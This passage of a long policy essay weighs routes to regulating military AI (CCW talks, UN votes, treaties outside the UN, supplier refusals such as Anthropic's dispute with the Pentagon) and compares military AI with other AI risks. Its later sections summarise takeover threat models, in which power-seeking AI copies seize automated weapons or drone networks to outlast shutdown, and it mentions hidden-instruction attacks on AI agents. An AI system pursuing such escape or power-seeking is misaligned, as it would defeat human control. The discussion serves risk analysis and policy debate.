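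The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

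The diplomat's description seems about right. Drafting an instrument goes further than listing its possible elements, but Russia and the United States can still weaken every sentence for two years and then refuse to make the text binding.

The best argument for continuing to press for the rule in Geneva is the CCW's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. States agreed to it before any army had used such lasers widely, and China, Russia and the United States have all joined. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas many now think they need autonomous drones.

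### What the General Assembly can do

On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the Geneva conference, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution that asked CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it and nine countries abstained. The vote took place in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The full Assembly votes on the committee's texts later, usually in December.

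The vote reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* did not show that 163 governments want a ban. The resolution did not say whether the instrument should be binding, so a government could vote yes and still want only voluntary guidelines. At least 65 of the countries that voted for it were missing from the campaign's list of 98 the following month.

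Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so they do not oblige any state to stop building a weapon, and this one did not change Russia's position. But they can put a government's position on record. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against this one, so American campaigners can ask their government what changed.

A resolution can also start a process, as Resolution 79/62 did. Adopted in December 2024, it led to consultations in New York the following May, which were open to the roughly one third of UN members that have not joined the CCW. A Dutch briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, explained the Geneva mandate and called it "a carefully crafted formula". Diplomats from small countries that cannot follow every Geneva session may first learn about the subject at such consultations.

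The Assembly's most useful power is adopting treaty texts by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The treaty binds only the states that have since joined it.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if Russia or the United States blocks a finished text. That possibility gives them a reason to keep working on the Geneva draft, but they risk spending two years weakening the text to satisfy Russia, failing anyway, and having only the weakened version to put to a vote. They could reduce that risk by keeping their own stronger draft and deciding in advance which concessions they would withdraw if consensus failed.

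The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows the limits of a majority vote. The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to convene a conference, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following July. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and no government has dismantled a warhead because of it. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less respectable.

### Treaties without the big armies

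Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the UN framework. Campaigners have wanted this for years. After the 2021 conference failed, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, pointed to the landmine and cluster munition treaties as models.

The landmine and cluster munition treaties both began after the CCW failed to ban the weapons. A review conference in May 1996 tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them, and that October Canada invited governments to come back within 14 months to sign a ban. They wrote it under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Ten years later, after CCW members refused to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway led a similar process that took 22 months from the first meeting to the signing in December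 2008. China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty.

The landmine treaty changed what its members did. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines. Legal international trade in the mines has almost stopped, and most countries that once made them no longer do. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013, according to Landmine Monitor, the research project of the campaign that pressed for the ban. But they rose to more than 6,000 in 2024, largely because of fighting and contamination in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine. These totals include casualties from unexploded bombs and from mines that rebels made themselves. Clearance and the end of some wars also explain part of the earlier fall.

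Some evidence suggests that the treaties influenced countries outside them. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the landmine ban changed the behaviour of non-members, including the United States. American forces have barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing fewer orders and the political climate. This suggests that a treaty can affect a company even if the company's government has rejected the treaty, because foreign customers and investors care about the rule.

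The restraint weakened when governments believed they needed the weapons. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and both armies have used cluster munitions there. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Then European members began to leave the landmine treaty. Red Roads Media's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty. Ukraine, which cannot withdraw from the landmine treaty during a war, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

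Supporters of these treaties can point out that about 160 states remain in the landmine treaty and that the five that left followed the legal procedure instead of cheating. But those five were among the members most likely to fight a large war, so their departure is better evidence of how the treaty holds under pressure than the continued membership of states with no hostile neighbour.

#### Would it work for autonomous weapons?

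The comparison with landmines is less favourable to a ban on autonomous weapons than campaigners usually suggest. By the 1990s many officers thought anti-personnel mines had limited value for a modern army, and several retired American generals publicly supported a ban. Ukraine and Russia, by contrast, both regard drones as essential, and jamming gives them a practical reason to add autonomy. Campaigners against mines could also show photographs of thousands of survivors, whereas there is no reliable count of the victims of autonomous weapons.

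Most governments would also give up little by signing, since they have no plans to build such weapons. The number of signatures would therefore be a poor guide to the treaty's effect. It would matter more whether the members included countries that export drones, cameras and targeting software, and whether they agreed to stop exporting parts for such weapons and to bar banks from financing the manufacturers. A treaty with those obligations that Germany and South Korea had joined might do more than one with 50 additional members that make none of these products.

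Allies of the United States would also need to know whether their soldiers could serve beside Americans who used the banned weapons. The cluster munition treaty expressly permits joint operations with countries that have not joined it. A similar clause would make a treaty on autonomous weapons easier for NATO members to accept, but it would also let them benefit from weapons they had promised not to use.

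A treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks could still set the stronger standard that Russia and the United States will not accept there. It would probably restrain middle-sized arms producers and give campaigners a rule to cite against everyone else. But an army that is losing a war is unlikely to give up autonomous drones because of a treaty.

### When a supplier refuses

Employees, researchers and companies do not need any government's permission to refuse work. They can also refuse to work on decision-support systems.

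#### Google and Project Maven

Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage for Project Maven in 2017. The following spring more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

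The protest succeeded at Google until February 2025, when the company removed the pledge from those principles. But it did not stop Maven. Palantir took on a growing part of the work, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System to about $1.3 billion. The strike near Barisha came after Google's contract had ended.

Google's withdrawal may have delayed the programme or made it worse. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say by how much, and it is unclear whether a delay would have saved lives. Better engineers might have built software that made fewer mistakes or found more people to attack.

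#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to 200 million dollars, and Claude ran on classified networks. But Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the demand on 26 February. He argued that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. This objection is about reliability, so it would weaken if the models improved. The Pentagon answered that it had no plans for either use, and that a private company should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

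The second point is serious because voters can remove a government but not the head of a company. Still, suppliers routinely refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe, and the government can buy from someone else.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to replace them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems, and it would also stop other defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

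Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different interim results:

- On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and a supply-chain designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech.
- On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

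So Anthropic had some protection from the wider federal ban but remained shut out of new Pentagon contracts. Neither order was a final ruling on whether the government had acted lawfully, so anyone citing the dispute should check for later rulings or a settlement.

#### Whether the use stops

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits, but its contract allowed all lawful uses and expressed the limits largely through existing laws and Pentagon policy. The published wording barred OpenAI's system from directing a weapon independently where law or policy required human control. That may not rule out much, because Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any particular weapon. OpenAI said the contract fixed those policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits. Outsiders would have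 to see the full contract to judge whether this is true.

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and Central Command used Claude through Maven. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have prevented that use, because the company had never objected to software that helps people choose targets. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have applied to the strike on the school in Minab if, as seems likely, a human approved the target. Advocates should therefore read a company's limits as carefully as they would a treaty.

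Whether a refusal prevents a use depends mostly on how soon another supplier can do the same job. The six-month deadline roughly indicates how long the government expected to need to replace Claude. If a competitor already has an equally good model and accepts looser terms, the refusal delays the use by a few months at most, and the work goes to a company with fewer scruples. If all the leading suppliers insisted on the same limit, the military would have to use a weaker model, build its own or change its plans. But each supplier would have an incentive to accept looser terms, and the penalties on Anthropic strengthened that incentive.

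Refusal can also work by making the terms of military contracts public, as Google's employees and Anthropic's lawsuit did, which gave legislators something to debate. A company that continues military work under conditions may also be able to insist on testing and logs. But it cannot easily check how the military uses its software on a classified network, and it may keep making concessions to protect its position.

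#### Researchers who say no

The clearest success for researchers was small. In April 2018 more than 50 scientists announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened an AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it. Within days the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the scientists called off the boycott. KAIST depended on foreign collaborators, and it gave up little by making the promise. The boycott did not stop Hanwha from making weapons.

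That July thousands of researchers and more than 160 organisations signed a Future of Life Institute pledge to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge's effect is hard to judge, since many signatories would never have done such work.

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, free software that recognises objects in images quickly enough to use on live video. In February 2020 he said he had given up computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its threat to privacy. Other programmers released a new version of YOLO two months later.

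Redmon's decision may still have been right, because a person can refuse to take part in something they think is wrong even if it will happen anyway. But advocates who ask researchers to give up careers should be honest about whether they are offering that reason or claiming that the sacrifice will prevent a military use. A boycott has a better chance of preventing a use when the target needs something only the boycotters can supply, as KAIST did. It has much less chance when the target needs only general software that anyone can copy.

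### Effect, speed and the cost of failing

| Place | Likely effect | Speed | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | A weak or voluntary text that major powers might accept | A draft by the end of 2028, and years more for states to join a protocol | Two more years of talks, and a draft weakened by concessions |
| General Assembly resolution | Publicity and a record of who opposes a treaty, with no duty on any army | Weeks to months | Low, mainly diplomats' and campaigners' time |
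| Treaty outside the CCW | Stronger rules for members and some pressure on companies elsewhere | 14 to 22 months in the two earlier cases, once states had committed themselves | A treaty without the main producers, which they could use as an excuse to leave other talks |
| Companies and researchers | Delay, publicity and sometimes better contract terms | Days to months | The work moves to a supplier with fewer limits, and employees may lose their jobs |

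Supportive governments can press for a rule in Geneva and prepare an outside treaty at the same time. They could use the next two years to agree on their own text and win over countries that export drone parts, while their diplomats continue in the CCW. The main danger is having no date for leaving. In 2028 Russia may well offer another two years of talks, and a tired majority could accept again. Supporters could announce now that if there is no binding text by the end of 2028, they will take their own draft to the Assembly or to a separate conference. That would also give Russia and the United States a reason to negotiate seriously, if they would rather shape a treaty than leave it to others.

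This plan would do nothing about software like Maven unless states widened the talks. An advocate mainly concerned with preventing another strike like the one in Minab should probably spend less time in Geneva and more on the contracts and national laws that govern the software. A donor may doubt that a ban is the right goal. Employees could ask their company to write record-keeping and an outside audit into its contract. If the company lost the contract for insisting on those terms, legislators could still require them of its replacement.

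## Comparing military AI with other AI risks

Money spent on military AI cannot be spent on other AI risks. Funders usually compare causes by their scale, their neglectedness (how few resources they already get) and their tractability (how much additional work would help). Military AI competes for funding mainly with loss-of-control risk, the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks, and discrimination and surveillance. These four areas overlap, since Lavender was a surveillance system as well as a targeting tool, and an army could lose control of its own weapons.

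### How large each problem is

Nobody has a reliable count of the people military AI has killed, and its role in the strike on the school in Minab is still unclear. Uppsala University counted 153,600 deaths in conflicts involving states in 2025. AI can have contributed to only some of them, so the figure is a rough upper limit on military AI's annual death toll.

The possible future losses are larger and even less certain. According to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), forecasters on the website Metaculus see a 75 per cent chance that small autonomous drones will kill more than 50 people outside any war before 2035. Aguirre guessed that the expected loss from nuclear war was between 500,000 and 140 million lives.

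Forecasts of loss of control vary even more. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025) collects several for 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. Most concern "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future.

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.00002% to more than 77% |
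| Carlsmith | The same | 5%, later more than 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | The same | 0.3%, then 1% after discussion |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in that tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% (median) |

If catastrophe meant killing all eight billion people now alive, the lowest answer would imply an expected loss of 1,600 lives and the highest more than six billion. A 0.06 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within 30 years would have the same expected death toll as 30 years of conflicts involving states at the 2025 rate. Even the superforecasters' estimates are above that chance when spread evenly over the decades they cover.

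None of these percentages is a reliable measurement. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and people who agree to review a report on the subject may be unusually worried about it. The percentages are better evidence that informed people disagree by several orders of magnitude.

For biological misuse, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity experts in 2025. The median expert saw a 0.3 per cent chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That increase means 1,200 expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 120,000 if it kills ten million. The result depends almost entirely on the size of the epidemic, which the question did not specify beyond the 100,000 minimum. There is no usable figure for cyberattacks,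 because estimates of the total cost of cybercrime, which run to trillions of dollars a year, do not separate the attacks that needed AI.

Discrimination and surveillance mostly deprive people of money, work or freedom, so a comparison by deaths puts them close to zero and misses most of the harm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. No worldwide total exists for such cases, and many victims never learn that software was involved.

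### Who already pays

Donors have rapidly increased their spending on AI safety. The largest amounts below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) covers Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's plans for 2026, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* breaks down that fund's earlier grants. In 2025, Humanity AI, a group of American foundations, promised 500 million dollars over five years. The military grants appear in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*.

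| Cause and funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety: Coefficient Giving | $351m | More than $1bn expected |
| AI safety: Longview | More than $60m | About $177m by June |
| AI safety: Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29m | $20–40m planned for all causes |
| AI safety: Macroscopic Ventures | No figure | $100m planned |
| Biosecurity: Coefficient Giving | $65m | More than $150m so far |
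| Biosecurity: Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $2m | No figure |
| AI's effects on society, including discrimination: Humanity AI | About $100m a year on average | The same |
| Military AI: two grants for one project, made in 2023 | No figure | No figure; the grants came to $200,000 |

The funding categories are imprecise. Coefficient's AI figure covers technical safety, security and the training of new researchers, some of which should reduce misuse as well as loss of control. Manifund, a funding platform, found 324.3 million dollars for 2025 in Coefficient's grants database, less than the 351 million Coefficient reports. Longview also funds nuclear work, and two funders may count the same grant. Given these uncertainties, plans for 2026 add up to about 1.3 billion dollars for AI safety. Governments also fund some work, including 27 million pounds that UK AISI, the British government's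 AI Security Institute, has announced for an international research fund.

The 200,000 dollars excludes what Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and many smaller groups spend on staff who work on military AI, and nobody seems to have added up that spending. But their work is mostly humanitarian. The two grants went to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for a project on how rival uncrewed forces could avoid an accidental war. At the project's workshop, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than ever before.

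Armies spend far more building these systems. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. That would be around nine billion dollars a year.

Another measure of neglect is the number of people working on a problem. Fenwick and Qureshi estimate that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, up from about 300 in 2022. There is no comparable count for military AI. Cybersecurity is not neglected by this measure, because companies everywhere pay to protect their networks.

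### What more effort could achieve

Efforts against discrimination have made the most visible progress. Auditors can test whether a program treats two groups differently, and courts can order compensation. The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in 2021 and promised affected parents at least 30,000 euros each.

Biological misuse also has specific remedies. The experts in the 2025 survey forecast that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together cut the annual risk from 1.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. A government could adopt both measures without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

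Loss of control is harder to judge. Fenwick and Qureshi report that 70 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted safety research to have higher priority. Most also thought that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was harder than other problems in the field. Funders can pay for experiments on today's models, but nobody knows how well the methods they produce will work on systems much more capable than the people checking them.

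The chance of progress on military AI depends a lot on what advocates ask for. Talks on a binding treaty have already lasted more than a decade, whereas one country could require targeting logs by passing a law. Founders Pledge thinks military AI may be easier to raise with policymakers than AI safety in general, because it matters to national security. But its importance to national security also makes armies reluctant to give anything up.

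### War as the neglected harm

Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues at the AI Now Institute argue that discussions of AI safety ignore military use, which they consider the use with the highest stakes. They say that military systems already fail, and that future autonomous weapons will inherit the faults of the systems armies are buying now. They also argue that promises about what AI will do in a few years help excuse the use of unreliable systems today.

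*“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, written by an AI researcher for Current Affairs, suggests two reasons why discussions of AI ethics neglect military uses. The first is that the Pentagon funds a lot of AI research, including through more than 20 contracts with Carnegie Mellon University, and scientists are unlikely to list killing among the possible harms of work that their funder wants for weapons. The second is a belief in Silicon Valley that the United States will use AI benevolently, so warnings about "bad actors" cover terrorists and China but not the Pentagon.

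The funding figures support the claim of neglect, at least among donors who rank AI risks. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes the same gap in academic work. The explanation for the neglect is less convincing, because the donors in the table do not depend on Pentagon contracts. They still spend most of their AI money on safety research, as people would if they sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone.

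Central Command has used Claude, so the Current Affairs writer's view that large language models had little military value is out of date. But the writer's main complaint is now stronger, because armies use some of the models that safety researchers study.

Neglect alone does not show that more money would help. AI Now's proposed moratorium would need the consent of armies that now rely on these systems, and neither source explains how to get it. Advocates who share the sources' view would do better to start with a demand that a single legislature could meet, such as requiring independent testing before its army buys a targeting tool.

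### Would a hostile AI need an army's weapons?

Fenwick and Qureshi's case for putting loss of control first has five steps:

1. Companies will probably build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, because these would be very valuable.
2. Developers cannot reliably choose those goals, and a system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being shut down and to gain power.
3. Such systems could take control away from people.
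4. Companies or governments may build them anyway, because they misjudge the danger or fear that a rival will do it first.
5. More work could reduce the danger, and too few people are doing it.

Automated weapons are a small part of this argument. In one scenario, companies run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI system, and the copies do much of the world's work before anyone discovers their goals. The copies might then seize automated weapons, but they might also make biological weapons or hack computer networks.

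In 2017, Bogosian argued that keeping autonomous weapons out of a superintelligent AI's reach would make little difference, because the AI could manipulate people, use biotechnology or build its own robots. On this view, a hostile AI that people can still stop will not destroy humanity, even if it controls some drones, and one that they cannot stop can get weapons for itself.

The dilemma leaves out the period in between. Engineers might be able to shut down a system this month but not next month, and a fleet of networked drones could help it survive until then. Fenwick and Qureshi accept that AI systems may be slow to act in the physical world until they have robots. An army's drones would shorten that delay.

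A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would do little about this, though, because armies would keep remote-controlled drones, autonomous weapons for attacking vehicles, and the networks that command both. A more useful rule would require armies to secure those networks and give people a way to disable the weapons without relying on the same software. Bogosian expects a capable military AI to be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier. But people still trick AI agents with instructions hidden in web pages, so it would be unwise to rely on that suspicion.

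### Weapons rules as practice for governing AI

Aguirre agrees that a treaty on powerful AI would matter more than one on weapons, but he thinks a weapons treaty could help bring it about. Both problems involve secrecy and rival states that may neglect safety to get ahead. Civilian bodies that write AI rules, such as the OECD, usually leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so governments get no practice negotiating the hardest issues. In 2020 Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place for military powers to start, because most AI researchers opposed them and few companies profited from them.

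Some readers of the LessWrong copy of Aguirre's post were not persuaded. One saw at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AI would come from work on science or commercial services, where a treaty about war might be the wrong tool. This reader also worried that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill needed for later rules. Another argued that AI safety advocates would lose policymakers' trust if they campaigned for a badly designed rule.

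Aguirre conceded that weapons rules would be a less relevant precedent if companies developed powerful AI with little military involvement. He doubted that goodwill runs out and thought one agreement makes the next easier. His preferred comparison was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the Soviet Union joined that treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, and the convention still has no inspectors. A government could similarly hide the training of a forbidden AI system inside an ordinary data centre. Weapons rules would therefore be useful practice mainly if they came with a way to check compliance, which most current proposals lack.

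The claim that this would be an easy start now looks wrong. A sceptic replying to Aguirre in 2020 expected agreement to become harder as the weapons proved useful in battle. Since then both sides in Ukraine have come to depend on drones, and the Geneva conference has ended without a commitment to binding rules.

Scharre thinks a safe transition to more powerful AI requires keeping human control of warfare, which connects the two causes without relying on a precedent. He fears a "battlefield singularity", when fighting moves too fast for people to follow. His view is plausible, since governments caught in a war they cannot stop are unlikely to agree on limits for AI laboratories. He considers a total ban unrealistic.

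Timing is a problem for Scharre's argument. He expects war at this speed to take decades to arrive, but Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, thinks AI that rivals people at almost all cognitive work could plausibly exist within one decade. If so, robot swarms may come too late to affect the transition. Scharre's argument applies better to cyberwarfare, where he expects armies to adopt AI fastest, and to systems that warn of nuclear attack.

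### Nuclear stability instead of a ban

Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, advised donors to Founders Pledge not to fund campaigns for a ban, because large humanitarian groups were already campaigning for one and he thought it less achievable than smaller agreements. He recommended research on how military AI could lead to nuclear war or a war between great powers. He also recommended confidence-building measures between the states most likely to use the weapons, and two states could begin these measures without waiting for everyone else.

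Scharre describes an early example of the kind of failure that worries Ruhl. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the chance of a surprise American attack, using signs such as how much blood the United States was stockpiling. KGB agents got credit for sending in reports, which led them to send in bad ones. A modern system might process the data better, but its designers still could not test it on real surprise attacks.

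The think tank's project on accidental war shows what Ruhl's approach produces. Its researchers found that a 2014 agreement between the United States and China on encounters at sea seemed to define military vessels to exclude uncrewed ones. They also considered having each side declare that its armed machines would not fire first. This work is detailed and cheap, and a government could use it, but a promise not to fire first is hard to verify.

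Founders Pledge also paid for talks between American and Chinese experts before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The talks may not have led to the agreement, and the two governments gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a computer to launch its missiles. Still, the agreement is more than campaigners for a ban have obtained from the two governments jointly.

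Some of the numbers used to support this position should be read carefully. Founders Pledge now writes that Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. That cannot be the average cost, since recorded deaths and drone production imply more than $10,000 per soldier killed.

Ruhl's priorities also offer little to people who live under one-sided bombing. A donor can accept this if preventing nuclear war matters more, but should not describe work on those priorities as a remedy for strikes like the one in Minab.

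### The case for leaving these weapons alone

Bogosian opposes the campaign altogether. In 2017 he argued that restricting one use of AI would hardly slow the technology, and that arms control seems to work only for weapons that states can do without. He also thought armies would be a good place to test AI, because the makers of machines that kill would face the strictest safety demands. In a longer essay, *On AI weapons* (2019), he concluded that AI weapons were more likely to do good than harm, though he was unsure enough to accept that someone might stay neutral.

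The point about arms control has held up well, as the departures from the landmine treaty suggest, but the point about testing has not, judging by the warnings that officials reportedly ignored before the Minab strike. Strict requirements improve safety only if someone outside the army can check whether it met them.

In the most useful part of the 2019 essay, Bogosian wanted people to worry less about accidents and more about who would control autonomous weapons in a domestic struggle for power, a danger the other positions mostly miss. Rulers have to keep their soldiers loyal because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines would refuse only if someone had designed them to. In the comments, Bogosian conceded to a critic that the weapons would probably do more to stabilise bad regimes than good ones, because democracies would be more reluctant to use them for policing.

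A commenter on Aguirre's post thought that one of the most troubling effects of autonomous weapons could be to let a dictatorship rule without popular support, since such a regime might last for a very long time. This risk is a reason to oppose at least some of these weapons, and it connects them to the campaign against surveillance. A treaty that applied only in war would not address it.

### Disagreements that evidence would not settle

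Better evidence would settle some of these disputes. Researchers could use strike logs to test whether targeting software increases civilian deaths, and it will become clear over time whether companies or armies develop the most powerful AI. But people who agree on the facts could still choose to support different causes.

Suppose a donation could either win compensation for 100 families whose homes an AI-assisted strike destroyed, or reduce the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. The second option saves 800 lives in expectation, so someone who counts only lives should take it. Others will feel that the families have a claim on the people who harmed them, and that it is wrong to pass them over for a benefit that will almost certainly never come. The disagreement grows if future generations count, because extinction would then be far worse than a war that killed most people but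 let humanity recover.

People also differ about how much their own country's actions should matter to them. An American may feel more responsible for a school hit by American missiles than for an equally deadly accident elsewhere, because the government acted in their name and with their taxes. Bogosian sets most such reasons aside because he is writing for consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results. Someone who accepts this responsibility can still divide their efforts, for example by voting and protesting against their own army's conduct while donating to another cause.

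Comparing these risks also depends on how we treat small probabilities. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present risks. Price (2024) replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, and he would not accept a higher risk from a technology that could kill everyone.

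The usual objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm always count, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That is true of most of the estimates Fenwick and Qureshi collected, though not of the lowest.

Price's rule helps to decide which risks deserve attention, but not which deserves the most money. Nuclear war also passes this test, so the rule supports Ruhl's and Aguirre's priorities too. Price wants people to work on present and future AI risks together.

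### What changed in 2026

When Ruhl wrote his report in 2022, much of the case was about weapons that might soon exist. Since then, Maven has become a routine part of American targeting, and according to Founders Pledge, the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026, so military AI is no longer mainly a future risk. Advocates can now challenge contracts and budgets, but they are also asking armies to restrict tools that commanders use every day.

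The politics of loss of control also changed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of the most advanced AI and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as Axios reported. If governments take this up directly, they will have less need for a weapons treaty as practice. But negotiators may still have to deal with weapons before they can limit anything else, because an army that expects its rival to use a slowdown to catch up in military AI will advise its government against one.

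Funding has changed the most. Coefficient expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024, when it committed $168 million. If the best projects get funded first, an extra million dollars should achieve less in AI safety now than it would have two years ago. That strengthens the relative case for small fields such as military AI, provided capable people are available to do the work. Ruhl found in 2022 that the military AI field was short of people as well as money, and even with a large grant, it takes time to train analysts who understand both machine learning and a subject such as the Chinese navy.

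## Checking whether attention to one AI risk takes from another

People who work on AI's present harms often accuse those who warn about extinction of drawing attention and money away from those harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. An advocate for the victims of AI-assisted strikes has a reason to argue against such warnings if the hypothesis is true, but would only antagonise possible allies by doing so if it is false.

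### What critics think goes missing

The best-known example is Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to compete over powerful AI, weakens the case for regulating tech companies and lets executives dominate the debate. It also warned that an arms race in military AI was "already under way", and closed by complaining that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*).

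Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, was more specific that October, writing that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2024) apply the argument to war. They think a focus on hypothetical dangers, such as AI helping to build a biological weapon, has "occluded a much-needed conversation" about the AI that armies already use for surveillance and targeting. Some recent versions of the argument are milder. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to building policy around superintelligence.

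Price and Connelly find it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which lists military misuse among the present concerns, gives a reason to think that attention to one risk may still reduce attention to another: institutions have limited attention, and people copy each other in deciding what to attend to.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of attention. A person can become more worried about extinction and about wrongful strikes at the same time. Front-page space, a donor's annual budget and a committee's time are more limited, although editors, donors and legislators can still fit in both risks by dropping something unrelated to AI. Public concern, press coverage, money and legislators' time therefore each need separate evidence on whether one risk takes from the other.

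Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess the accusation that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For this to be true, they argue, such talk would have to increase hype and investment, help executives dominate policy debates, and turn both company-led discussion and politicians' proposals towards the future, all at the expense of attention to present harms. They find little evidence for most of this. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and note that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates by playing risks down. They accept that some trade-offs are possible. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

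### Public concern

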